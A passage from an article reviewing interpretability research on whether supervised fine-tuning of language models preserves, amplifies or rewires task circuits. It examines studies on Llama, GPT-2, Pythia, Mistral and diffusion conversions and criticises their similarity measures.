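Goat's accuracy is 0.16 higher than Llama's. With only the attention heads from Llama's circuit active, accuracy rises from 0.66 in Llama to 0.73 in Goat, so 0.07 of the gain appears inside the old circuit and the other 0.09 depends on heads outside it. For FLoat, the split is 0.06 and 0.10. These shares are rough because each accuracy, measured on 500 prompts, has a standard error of about 0.02. Some of the 0.07 may also come from the MLP blocks, all of which stayed active. Vicuna has the highest faithfulness of the fine-tuned models but is the weakest test, since its accuracy on the task barely changed.

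Prakash and colleagues then searched for the circuit again in Goat and found 175 heads. If all 72 of Llama's heads were among them, the Jaccard similarity would still be only $72/175$, or 0.41. They describe the new circuit as roughly a superset of the old one, but their own counts show a looser fit:

| Group | Heads in Llama | Heads in Goat | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Fetchers | 40 | 68 | 27 |
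| Position Transmitters | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Position Detectors | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Structure Readers | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 175 | 54 |

With 54 heads recurring in the same group, the similarity is

$$J = \frac{54}{72 + 175 - 54} = \frac{54}{193} \approx 0.28$$

The totals for FLoat are identical. Both numbers for Goat are correct, but the old circuit's 89% faithfulness suggests preservation, while its 0.28 similarity to Goat's own circuit suggests replacement. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) faces the same difficulty in interpreting edges and stops using the word "rewiring" after a causal test of the differences gave mixed results.

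The low similarity is partly a result of the search. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include. Prakash and colleagues took the top 90 heads in Llama and the top 200 in Goat and FLoat, then pruned those that contributed little. Starting with 200 heads in Llama might have produced a larger circuit with more in common with Goat's. SFT also doesn't always spread a task over more components. In *Circuit Condensation*, ordinary SFT concentrated importance on fewer components in 23 of 32 cases.

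The "added" heads may not be new to the task, either. When Prakash and colleagues silenced the heads outside Goat's circuit in Llama, keeping Llama's own weights, accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. That is about two-thirds of Goat's improvement, without any training. They suspect that some of the silenced heads interfere with the correct answer. If so, arithmetic training may have strengthened helpful heads that Llama already had, or weakened the interfering ones. But FLoat's circuit reached only 0.69 in Llama, so the effect depends a good deal on which heads the search selects.

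The evidence on roles is also weaker for the added heads than for the original ones. In Llama, 59 of the 72 heads passed the test for their group's role, compared with only 89 of 175 in Goat. The Structure Readers grew most in proportion, from 5 heads to 39, and nobody has identified their function. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the added heads have exactly the same functions as the original ones, which seems right for most of the Value Fetchers but is an open question for many of the others.

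A few of Llama's heads may have changed roles during fine-tuning. Five of its Value Fetchers are among Goat's Position Transmitters, at the same token position. But in FLoat, which was fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems as Goat, four of those five are still Value Fetchers. The switch could be an effect of LoRA, or noise in how the search sorts heads into groups.

Cross-model patching partly locates the source of the improvement. Patching the outputs of Goat's Value Fetchers into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, but this patch comes too late in the model to show where the gain originates. Patching in the outputs of Goat's Position Transmitters, which Llama's own Value Fetchers then processed, also raised accuracy. At least part of the gain therefore comes from better positional information in a form the base model can still use.

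### Old abilities under a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied transformers whose abilities they had chosen themselves, whereas researchers have to discover the abilities Llama acquired in pretraining. They compiled some of these models directly from short programs, using a tool called Tracr. The others were small models of about 3 million weights, which they pretrained on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

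In the main experiment, pretraining taught a model to count a's, with b as the target in only one counting task in a thousand. Fine-tuning then asked only for the number of b's. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model can answer all of these correctly by counting the a's and adding one. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small added step a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes

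$$g(f(x)), \qquad \text{here } f(x) = \text{number of a's}, \quad g(n) = n + 1$$

A string with 12 a's and 13 b's gives 13, which is correct, but a string with 12 a's and 5 b's also gives 13, which is wrong. The trained model behaved this way at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, scoring 100% on strings with the pattern and 0% on strings without it.

Fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy at counting a's from 100% to 17.5% on strings without the pattern. Jain and colleagues used three methods to show that the model retained the ability, although its answers made the ability look erased.

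The first test was to prune the neurons whose removal should, according to the gradient, most improve the model's original ability to count a's. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and weakened the new one. In a compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60 percentage points. Choosing neurons by this gradient slightly optimises the model for the old task, but so few deletions seem unlikely to build a counting algorithm from nothing.

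They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's activations. In most settings, the probes recovered the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's residual stream about as well as from the pretrained model's, so the information survives fine-tuning, although the model may no longer use it.

The third method, called reverse fine-tuning, was to train the model on the old task again. If pretraining had included plenty of b's, the ability to count a's returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. If b's had been rare, which is when wrappers form, it took about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count b's and then fine-tuned to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and the larger of the two learning rates. Recovery was faster than learning in both cases, but by less in the case the wrapper account is meant to explain.

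Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and retraining in a setting closer to ordinary language, using a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing plot twists. Under the harshest of their three procedures and the larger learning rate, 12% of its stories still had a twist. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, 56% did, against 31% for a control model pretrained without twists. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. These percentages are noisy, and nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The training loss is more reliable and shows the same pattern. The fine-tuned model's loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

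In another of their experiments, fine-tuning left an ability in place but changed which inputs trigger it. During pretraining, one task token was used for counting any letter, and two others were used only for counting a's. After fine-tuning to count b's with the general token, the model failed to count a's when the prompt contained that token. It still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining.

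### Where the wrapper account fails

Jain and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning with a learning rate 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, because higher rates can make a model lose old abilities. In their appendices, a compiled counting model fine-tuned at a rate of 0.1 learned to count b's but stopped attending to a's, and further training could not restore the old ability. At 0.01, it learned the new task and still attended to a's.

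No single learning rate is always safe, however. Another compiled model sorts a list of letters in its first block and reads off the fifth largest in its last. Fine-tuning trained it to output a letter at a different rank. A rate of 0.0001 preserved the sorting and changed only which letter the model read, giving 91% accuracy. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorting, and the model did poorly on the new task. A rate of 0.1 also damaged the sorting, but accuracy reached 99%, so the model must have replaced the old mechanism with another.

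The fine-tuning data matter as much as the learning rate. A wrapper forms when the data let the model use its old ability as a shortcut. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned the model that had rarely seen b's on strings with no fixed relation between a's and b's. At the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its accuracy at counting b's rose from 27% to nearly 100%, and its accuracy at counting a's fell to about 10%. They accept that the model learned to count b's during fine-tuning, which fits poorly with their main finding that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying capabilities.

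### Training on the task itself

The models in the entity-tracking study were fine-tuned on arithmetic or conversations rather than on the box task itself. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained directly on a task whose circuit researchers already knew in detail. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 indirect-object sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at several points. Training steps therefore increased a hundredfold while the data volume stayed the same.

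Before fine-tuning, the indirect object's logit exceeded the subject's by 3.55 on average. The table shows how this difference grew and how much the result changed when Chhabra and colleagues ran only the original circuit's heads instead of the newly found circuit.

| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Change without the added heads | Share of new circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
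| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2% |

After 100 epochs, nearly all of the improvement came from the old heads, even though the circuit had grown by about 40% since the first epoch. Chhabra and colleagues call this amplification. The added heads mattered early on, but their share of the improvement shrank as the old heads grew stronger. In the box study, by contrast, more than half of Goat's gain depended on heads outside the old circuit. The two results differ less than they appear to, because the box study measured accuracy rather than logit difference. A small contribution to a logit can decide which answer ranks first, so it can greatly affect accuracy even when it is a tiny share of a large logit difference.

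Individual heads mostly did more of what they had done before. A Name Mover in layer 9 attended less to the subject and wrote the indirect object more strongly. The Negative Name Movers, which lower the correct answer's score, also became stronger, which is odd if training simply strengthens whatever helps with the task. One Backup Name Mover in layer 10 changed its role and began to act as a regular Name Mover, with its direct contribution rising from 0.4 to 1.8 within three epochs. Backups can already do this job, so training seems to have strengthened an existing ability rather than created a new one.

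Chhabra and colleagues found the same result on a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1717 to the year 17" with a later year. After three epochs of fine-tuning, one important attention head wrote the starting year about twice as strongly (36.72, up from 17.31), while its attention pattern stayed much the same.

### When the data ask for a different answer

The same study contains the clearest evidence that components can stay in a circuit while their roles change. Chhabra and colleagues changed the last word of the indirect-object sentences, so that the model learned to write "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Within five epochs, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The heads responsible were mostly from the original circuit. The Name Movers now copied the subject, and the Negative Name Movers suppressed the subject instead of the indirect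 object. The S-Inhibition Heads, which normally steer attention away from the subject, lost nearly all their influence.

In another version, a random name replaced the correct one. After three epochs, the mechanism behind the correct answer had largely broken down. The S-Inhibition Heads had begun to turn attention away from both names, and the Name Movers could no longer copy the right one. For a sample prompt, the model still ranked the correct name, "Mary", first, but only 0.62 logits above the fifth-placed "Stephanie".

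A list of components would show little change in either model. Chhabra and colleagues stress that the corruption is localised, meaning that training altered the old circuit and added little outside it. This shows where training acts, but some of these heads ended up doing the reverse of their old job, which is evidence against components keeping their roles. The box and indirect-object heads did keep their roles, but their training improved the old behaviour and put no pressure on them to change.

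A few epochs of retraining on the correct sentences also reversed the damage. The original mechanisms returned, stronger than in the base model, and the recovered circuits were 95% and 96% faithful. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity. The old mechanism may have survived in some latent form, as in the wrapper account, or the weights may have moved so little that the nearest solution to the original task was the original one. A comparison with a model that had never had the circuit, like the controls Jain and colleagues used, would help distinguish these explanations.

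### SFT compared with other training methods

More recent work extends the argument beyond SFT. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), for example, treats a model's tendency to follow misleading cues as a pretrained mechanism that later training tunes. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) compares methods most directly. It measures how often a model follows the prompt when the prompt contradicts something the model has memorised.

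The study trained copies of one 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model in nine ways. Three used SFT. Five used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates a group of answers and training favours those that score above the group's average. One used DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The starting model followed the prompt in 55.8% of the cases where it clearly chose one side. SFT on 1,500 examples, 78% of them with such conflicts, raised this rate by an average of 6.3 percentage points over four runs. SFT without conflicts accounted for about 2 of those points. DPO added 9.2 points, and the two GRPO versions tested in repeated runs added so little that the effect may be zero.

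Gupta and Gupta then disabled each attention head in turn, in the starting model and in six of the trained ones, and listed the eight heads that mattered most to each model on the conflict task. Each trained model shared seven or eight of these with the starting model, out of 336 heads. Two sets of eight chosen at random would share 0.2 on average. Gupta and Gupta also ran the same search on a fact-recall task, to check that they hadn't just found heads that matter for every task. The two tasks had no top heads in common. Disabling the conflict heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the conflict task and by only 0.35 on recall.

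This is a cleaner result than the 54 of 72 heads in Goat, partly because a list of the top eight leaves out the weaker heads, where most of the disagreement is likely to be. The overlap doesn't explain the gains, because it was just as high in the GRPO models, which hardly improved.

The evidence about the gains comes from a single direction in the activations. Before any training, Gupta and Gupta averaged the starting model's activations on prompts where it followed the context, and subtracted the average for prompts where it followed its memory. Adding this direction to the starting model made it follow the context more often, up from 46.7% to 58.4% on a test set where the DPO model reached 75.9%. That recovers

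$$\frac{58.4 - 46.7}{75.9 - 46.7} \approx 0.40$$

or 40% of DPO's improvement without training. At the largest dose that passed all their checks for side effects, the figure was 35%. The rest might come from stronger use of the same mechanism at other layers, or from something new.

Gupta and Gupta also subtracted the direction from the trained models. In the SFT model, the share of answers that followed the context fell to 26.7%, compared with 67.2% after subtracting a random direction of the same size. They take this as evidence that the SFT gain depends on the old direction. But 26.7% is well below the starting model's 46.7%, so the subtraction removed much more than the gain. The result shows that the trained model still relies on this direction to follow the context, but it can't show that the gain specifically depends on it.

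Two features of the design also limit the conclusion. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the "pre-existing" mechanisms may come from earlier fine-tuning. The nine recipes differ in data as well as method, so the differences between SFT, DPO and GRPO can't be attributed to the method alone.

### What the base models could already do

The main objection to this evidence is that most of the base models could already do the task. Llama answered 66% of the box questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing. Qwen already followed the prompt more often than not. GPT-2 small almost always ranked the indirect object above the subject before Chhabra and colleagues trained it. Fine-tuning raised its logit difference from 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, to 26.83, which makes it about 450 billion times as probable. When a model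 can already do the task, there is little need for a second mechanism, since gradient descent can lower the loss straight away by strengthening the existing one.

This bias is hard to avoid because a circuit search needs a behaviour that the base model performs well. Researchers who start from a known circuit therefore tend to pick tasks on which fine-tuning is likely to preserve it. Prakash and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the mechanism in a fine-tuned model can reveal how the base model would do a task that it struggles with. Their results don't support going that far, because the base Llama model didn't struggle with the box task.

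One reply is that the bias reflects ordinary practice. Jain and colleagues argue that pretraining data are so broad that a model probably already has some ability relevant to a new task. This is plausible for teaching a chatbot to be polite, but a model can have a relevant ability and still be unable to do the task. Counting a's is relevant to counting b's, but the model that properly learned to count b's nearly stopped counting a's. This is also the only case here in which the base model mostly failed at the new task and the data offered no shortcut. The arithmetic tasks on which Wang, Hu and colleagues found large changes in the connections are more like this case than like the box task.

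## Evidence that the connections between components change

Wang, Hu and colleagues chose their arithmetic tasks to avoid this bias towards competent base models. They looked for tasks on which a base model does badly but improves a lot with training. People usually fine-tune models for tasks like these.

### Arithmetic the base model mostly gets wrong

Their main model is Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on five kinds of problem. Addition and subtraction came in five versions, and the table shows three of them.

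| Task | Examples | Base accuracy | After LoRA (rank 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 5,000 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 5,000 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 5,000 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 2,000 | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 5,000 | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 2,500 | 18.8% | 92.8% |
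| Evaluating a linear function | 5,000 | 32.0% | 98.6% |

Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and kept the rest for finding circuits and measuring accuracy. With 32 examples per update and two or four passes through the data, each run took only roughly 100 to 500 updates.

Wang and colleagues scored every edge with EAP-IG before fine-tuning and at each of ten checkpoints, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. The corrupted prompts changed one element, such as the operation in a sum or one term of a sequence. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks throughout, and 77.5% for sums before fine-tuning. Faithfulness only requires the circuit to reproduce the model's output, so a circuit can be faithful even for sums the model gets wrong. To check that the circuits were stable, the researchers altered between 10% and 90% of the problems and searched again. The edges they found in Pythia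 changed less than those in a randomly initialised model.

The base model has a consistent set of edges that respond to the numbers and the operation, but these edges don't form a working method for arithmetic that fine-tuning could preserve or replace.

### How fast the edges change

Wang and colleagues measure change between neighbouring checkpoints:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n \, S_0}$$

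Here $S_0$ is the number of edges (or nodes) in the first circuit, $c_1$ is the number that enter or leave the circuit between the start and the first checkpoint, $c_2$ is the number that do so between the first and second checkpoints, and so on for all $n$ intervals. If a circuit starts with 1,000 edges, and 300 change in the first interval and 100 in the second, the rate is 20%. For sums, sequences and least common multiples, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes.

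The formula adds up the changes between successive checkpoints. An edge that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next therefore counts twice, although its return restores the original circuit. The rate can be high even if the final circuit differs little from the first.

The number of changes fell as training went on and accuracy rose, which Wang and colleagues describe as the circuit converging. A declining learning rate would also reduce the number of changes, since smaller updates move fewer edges across the cutoff.

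They also compared the first and last circuits directly, using a stricter cutoff that kept only the strongest edges. Most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and most of the added nodes were in the middle and later layers. The early layers hardly changed. The circuits for tasks other than addition and subtraction relied more on later layers.

The difference between edges and nodes also appeared with full fine-tuning and with two other methods that train few weights, AdaLoRA and IA3. It also appeared on addition and subtraction in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. OPT, the largest, had the highest change rates. IA3 had lower rates than LoRA and AdaLoRA, which Wang and colleagues attribute to it having fewer trainable weights. IA3 only learns multipliers for activations the model already computes, so rescaling alone can change which edges are in the circuit.

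### Why edges have more room to change

A transformer has far more edges than nodes. Pythia-1.4B has 410 nodes, counting each head, each MLP block, the input and the output as one node each. It has about 231,000 edges under the counting rule that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, so the top 5% would be about 11,600 edges. The edge count depends on the convention used. *Circuit Condensation* counts only 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small because it gives all the heads in a layer one shared attention input. The number of nodes is the same under both conventions.

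Dividing by $S_0$ corrects for the larger number of edges, but not for the way the node set depends on the edge set. In the usual procedure, which *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes, researchers rank the edges, keep the top ones and discard a node only if none of its edges remain.

Purely random turnover can produce the ratio of edge change to node change that Wang and colleagues report. Suppose each edge has a 20% chance of dropping out, independently of the others, and a node leaves when it loses all its edges. A node with one edge then has a 20% chance of leaving, while a node with three edges has a chance of $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If half the nodes are of each kind, about 10% of nodes leave, so edges change about twice as fast as nodes. If two-thirds of the nodes have three edges, the ratio is 2.8. The ratio to expect in Pythia depends on how unevenly the edges are spread over the nodes,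 and Wang and colleagues give no baseline for it.

An added edge isn't a new wire, either. Every component can already read the output of every earlier one through the residual stream. An edge joins the circuit when its score rises above the cutoff, and this can happen because an existing component gets stronger. Take two senders, A and B, two receivers, C and D, and a circuit made of the three highest-scoring edges:

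| Edge | Score before | Score after A becomes 50% stronger |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | 6 | 9 |
| B → C | 5 | 5 |
| B → D | 4 | 4 |
| A → D | 3 | 4.5 |

For example, a circuit might contain the edges A → C, B → C and B → D before fine-tuning, with A → D replacing B → D afterwards. All four nodes remain, but the Jaccard similarity of the edges is 2/4, or 0.5. B works exactly as before and A only does more of what it already did, so Chhabra and colleagues would call this amplification, even though it would count as rewiring if measured by changed edges.

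Wang and colleagues' finding that edges change can be reconciled with the studies that found circuits preserved. Wang and colleagues also found high node similarity before and after fine-tuning, and Prakash and colleagues did not compare edges.

### CircuitLoRA

If the changing edges matter for learning, giving the layers that contain them more capacity to change should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method they call CircuitLoRA. They fine-tuned a model, compared its circuit with the base model's, and added up the differences in edge scores for each layer. They then trained the base model again with a LoRA rank of 32 in the five layers with the largest totals and 8 in the others. As a control, they gave the higher rank to five random layers.

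| Method | Share of weights trained | Sums up to 300 | Multiplication and division | Sequences | Least common multiple | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4% | 95.5% | 83.4% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 81.7% | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 99.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.2% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 100.0% |

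Each LoRA result is an average over five runs. Across all nine datasets, including the other ranges for sums, CircuitLoRA beat LoRA by an average of 2.5 percentage points and the random-layer control by 4.0. When CircuitLoRA used ranks of 64 and 32, its advantage over LoRA at rank 32 shrank to 1.2 points. A practical drawback is that CircuitLoRA needs a fine-tuned model before it can start.

If the two methods otherwise trained alike, the comparison with random layers shows that CircuitLoRA's choice of layers is useful. They may not have, because CircuitLoRA also used different learning rates in its selected layers. Ordinary LoRA used $3 \times 10^{-4}$, while those layers used $6 \times 10^{-4}$ on sequences, where CircuitLoRA gained most, and 4 or $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on sums. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the random layers got the same increase. If they didn't, part of the gain may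 come from the higher rates.

Even a clean result would be weak evidence about individual connections. LoRA changes the weights of a whole layer, and a layer with many changed edges probably also has large gradients and components whose outputs have grown. Choosing layers by either of these simpler measures might work just as well. To test whether the new edges cause the improvement, researchers would have to block those edges in the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

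Another experiment suggests that CircuitLoRA doesn't need the exact edges. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, after it had initially solved under 1% of them. CircuitLoRA reached 67.2% with the circuit for these problems and 65.5% with the combined circuits for the separate one-step tasks, compared with 62.3% for random layers. The combined circuit shared only 69 of its 100 strongest edges with the two-step circuit, so roughly identifying the important layers was enough for most of the gain over random layers.

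### Does starting competence explain the disagreement?

Wang and colleagues attribute their different findings to the base model's low accuracy. Their own experiments can't test this, because they include no task that Pythia had already mastered. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, made the comparison within one model, Mistral-7B. They trained it on a target task while also trying to preserve its answers to OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Instead of counting edges that enter or leave a circuit, they measured how much each edge's causal effect $I$ changed:

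$$\text{CD} = \sum_{e} \left| I_{\text{after}}(e) - I_{\text{before}}(e) \right|$$

where the sum runs over every edge $e$. Each edge connects two individual weight matrices, such as one head's output matrix and a later head's query matrix. They then scaled this circuit distance so that tasks with larger logits would not automatically score higher. The measure has no cutoff, so an edge that barely crosses one can't count as a full change.

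They also measured stability by finding two circuits in the same model, each from a random fifth of the data, and correlating the two edge rankings. A stability of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Starting accuracy | Tasks | Attention distance ($10^{-5}$) | MLP distance ($10^{-5}$) | Attention stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Boolean logic, arithmetic, agreement | 1.35–1.89 | 0.67–1.11 | 0.45–0.53 |
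| Above 70% | Pronoun gender, sentiment, Winogrande | 0.89–1.12 | 0.59–0.95 | 0.68–0.85 |
| 100% | 500 correctly answered examples of each of the same three | 0.80–1.06 | 0.74–0.89 | 0.80–0.85 |

Attention circuits changed more on every task the model started out bad at than on any task it was already good at, while for MLP blocks the two ranges overlap. The attention result supports the competence explanation, but less strongly than the ranges suggest, because the weak and strong groups contain different tasks, and arithmetic may need more rewiring than sentiment at any level of skill. The circuits for the weak tasks were also less stable, so part of their larger change is probably measurement noise.

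The edges changed even on examples that Mistral already answered correctly, and the distance was about the same as for the other mastered tasks. But accuracy on those examples fell by 2.7 to 6.9 percentage points during training, so the result doesn't show that edges change while a behaviour stays intact.

The competing objective of preserving other tasks explains only a little of the movement. When Chen, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral only to repeat a pattern from earlier in the text, its attention distance was 1.43. When it also had to preserve ten other tasks, the distance was 1.85. The number of training examples seemed to matter even less. On the indirect-object task, the distance was 1.57 with 500 examples and 1.50 with 100,000.

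They conclude that attention circuits change drastically while MLP circuits stay relatively stable. The same counting problem may affect this comparison, because circuit distance is a sum over edges and a transformer has far more edges into and out of attention heads than between MLP blocks. Dividing the distance by the number of edges would make the comparison fairer.

### Losing edges without gaining any

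Training can also change edge sets a great deal by making most of a circuit unnecessary, as the method in *Circuit Condensation* was designed to do. Across four tasks and eight models, its circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models at comparable accuracy, and they were smaller in 30 of 32 cases. The same search with fixed weights gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so the weight updates account for most of the reduction.

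The surviving edges were mostly old ones. In the median case, the untouched model's circuit contained every edge of the condensed circuit, compared with 8% of a random set of the same size. If one circuit lies entirely inside another that is eight times larger, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{1}{8} \approx 0.13$$

even though training has added no edge. A low similarity therefore can't distinguish pruning from rewiring, and researchers need to report additions and removals separately, as Wang and colleagues do in their diagrams.

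The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small also kept its function. The condensed version had 24 heads, 17 of them from the published circuit, including all three main Name Movers. The S-Inhibition Heads still seemed to play the same role. Replacing their signal with the one from another sentence changed the answer as predicted in 93% of pairs, compared with 65% in the unmodified model.

Ordinary SFT also shrank circuits, but by less. Circuits found after standard LoRA training were about half the size of those in the models before fine-tuning, and 4.7 times larger than the condensed ones. The eightfold reduction therefore shows how much training can shrink a circuit when it is designed to do so.

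### From predicting the next word to filling in blanks

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines a much larger change in training. Most language models are autoregressive, predicting each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA. Dream and DiffuLLaMA are diffusion models that other teams made by training the two autoregressive models further. For each task, they kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores and, separately, the 100 most important components. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Qwen and Dream.

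| Task | Accuracy before | Edge similarity | Component similarity | Average layer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 96% / 97% | 0.193 / 0.088 | 0.105 / 0.124 | 17.5 → 20.4 / 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 96% / 94% | 0.290 / 0.054 | 0.515 / 0.117 | 18.7 → 14.4 / 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 24% / 25% | 0.008 / 0.032 | 0.093 / 0.081 | 16.5 → 4.8 / 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 63% / 64% | 0.225 / 0.018 | 0.429 / 0.124 | 13.7 → 3.8 / 13.1 → 3.9 |

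In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, so each step has to fit the final result. Qwen and Dream shared only about 16 of their 1,000 edges on this task, and the important computation moved from the middle of the network to the early layers, which changed least in Pythia.

On the indirect-object task, Qwen and Dream shared about 320 edges. Their similarity was only 0.193, but removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. Kong and colleagues conclude that training preserves the old computation when it suits the task and reorganises it when the task depends on the whole text.

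This pattern partly follows starting accuracy, since Countdown had the lowest accuracy and nearly the least edge overlap. But in Qwen, the missing-phrase task started at 63% accuracy and the indirect-object task at 96%, yet the missing-phrase task kept slightly more of its edges. Kong and colleagues used only prompts that both models answered correctly, so the differences on Countdown are between two successful computations, whereas the Pythia comparison was between failing and successful arithmetic.

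Kong and colleagues' results show little sign of a stable set of components with new connections between them. In six of the eight comparisons, component similarity was below 0.13. The researchers ranked components by importance instead of including every component attached to a selected edge, so a component could drop off the list without losing all its edges. The edge-based rule is more forgiving and may partly explain the high component similarity in other studies.

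These results are less informative about SFT itself, because turning an autoregressive model into a diffusion model changes the objective, the direction in which the model processes text and the way it generates answers, as well as the training data. Kong and colleagues attribute the differences to the whole process and don't try to separate the effects of its parts.

### Circuits located before training

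Some fine-tuning methods find the circuit for a task in the base model and then train only the components in it. This works best if the circuit after training uses the same components. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the approach by training 800 components of Mistral-7B, roughly a fifth of the total, chosen either from the base model's circuit or at random. On five tasks, training either set did better than updating every weight, but the circuit components had no clear advantage over the random ones. For arithmetic, they then trained the base model again, updating only components selected from the circuit of a fully fine-tuned model. This worked better, both for arithmetic and for preserving the model's answers to science questions.

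CircuitLoRA has the same advantage, since it chooses its layers using a model that has already learned the task. Both results suggest that the circuit after training is a better guide to which weights to train than the circuit before training. They are weaker evidence that the mechanism itself moved, because the weights that are easiest to improve may lie outside the components that perform the task before training, even if those components still perform it afterward.

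Papers on removing knowledge from a model often report that locating the knowledge first helps a great deal. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because knowledge sits mainly in MLP blocks, whose circuits change less. In their own test, using the circuit worked better than choosing at random by 2.0 percentage points for removing biological knowledge, and by only 0.3 for removing the ability to repeat patterns. The larger gain for knowledge fits their explanation, but the differences are small.

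In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) measured the mismatch more directly. They ranked the components of Mistral-7B by causal effect before and after full fine-tuning and compared the top 50. On four tasks, including the indirect-object task, only 9 to 12 components (18% to 24%) were in both lists, though chance would give about one. Gupta and Gupta found much higher overlap, with seven or eight matches out of eight. Some of the gap probably comes from the unit of comparison. Chen, Zhu and Wang treat each weight matrix as a component, so a head that matters through its query matrix before fine-tuning and through its output matrix afterward counts as a mismatch. A list of 50 also includes more components with small effects.

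They then tried to predict the later ranking without running the full training. They fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data, which gives a small weight change $\Delta\theta$, and extend it $K$ times further in the same direction. If $E(\theta)$ is a component's estimated effect and $S(\theta)$ is the gradient of that effect with respect to the weights, the prediction is

$$E(\theta^{I}) \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta$$

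where $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta^{I}$ for the weights after full training. The formula averages the slope at the two ends of the path and multiplies it by the path's length. For example, if an effect starts at 1 and grows by 0.2 per step at the start and 0.4 at the end, the predicted effect after ten steps is $1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4$.

The best values of $K$ provide some indirect support for the competence explanation. The predictions worked best with $K$ between 10 and 80 for Boolean logic and arithmetic, where starting accuracy was near zero, and with $K$ below 10 for tasks the model could already do fairly well. Circuits for unfamiliar tasks therefore seem to lie further along the path of training. However, some of the more familiar tasks also have low overlaps in the top 50, so starting competence can't be the whole explanation.

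The predictions matched 28% to 36% of the final top 50, which is an improvement but still misses most of those components. Chen, Zhu and Wang also chose the ranges for $K$ by checking them against fully trained models, so the method looks more predictive than it would be on a new task.

The training results give some evidence against the claim that circuits found before fine-tuning are misleading. On arithmetic, using the base model's circuit to assign LoRA ranks beat a random choice by 7 percentage points, and using it to select individual weights to train beat a random choice by 12. In the second setting, however, training all the weights gave only 15.7% accuracy on seven-option questions, where guessing gives about 14%. That comparison may therefore mainly show which restrictions make training work at that learning rate.

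The overlap figures also lack a baseline for judging how low 20% is. Chen, Zhu and Wang compare each base circuit with one from a fully trained model, but they do not compare circuits from two models trained on the same data with different random seeds. If those two circuits shared only 40% of their top components, much of the apparent change would not reflect the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one.

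## How much measured circuits vary without any fine-tuning

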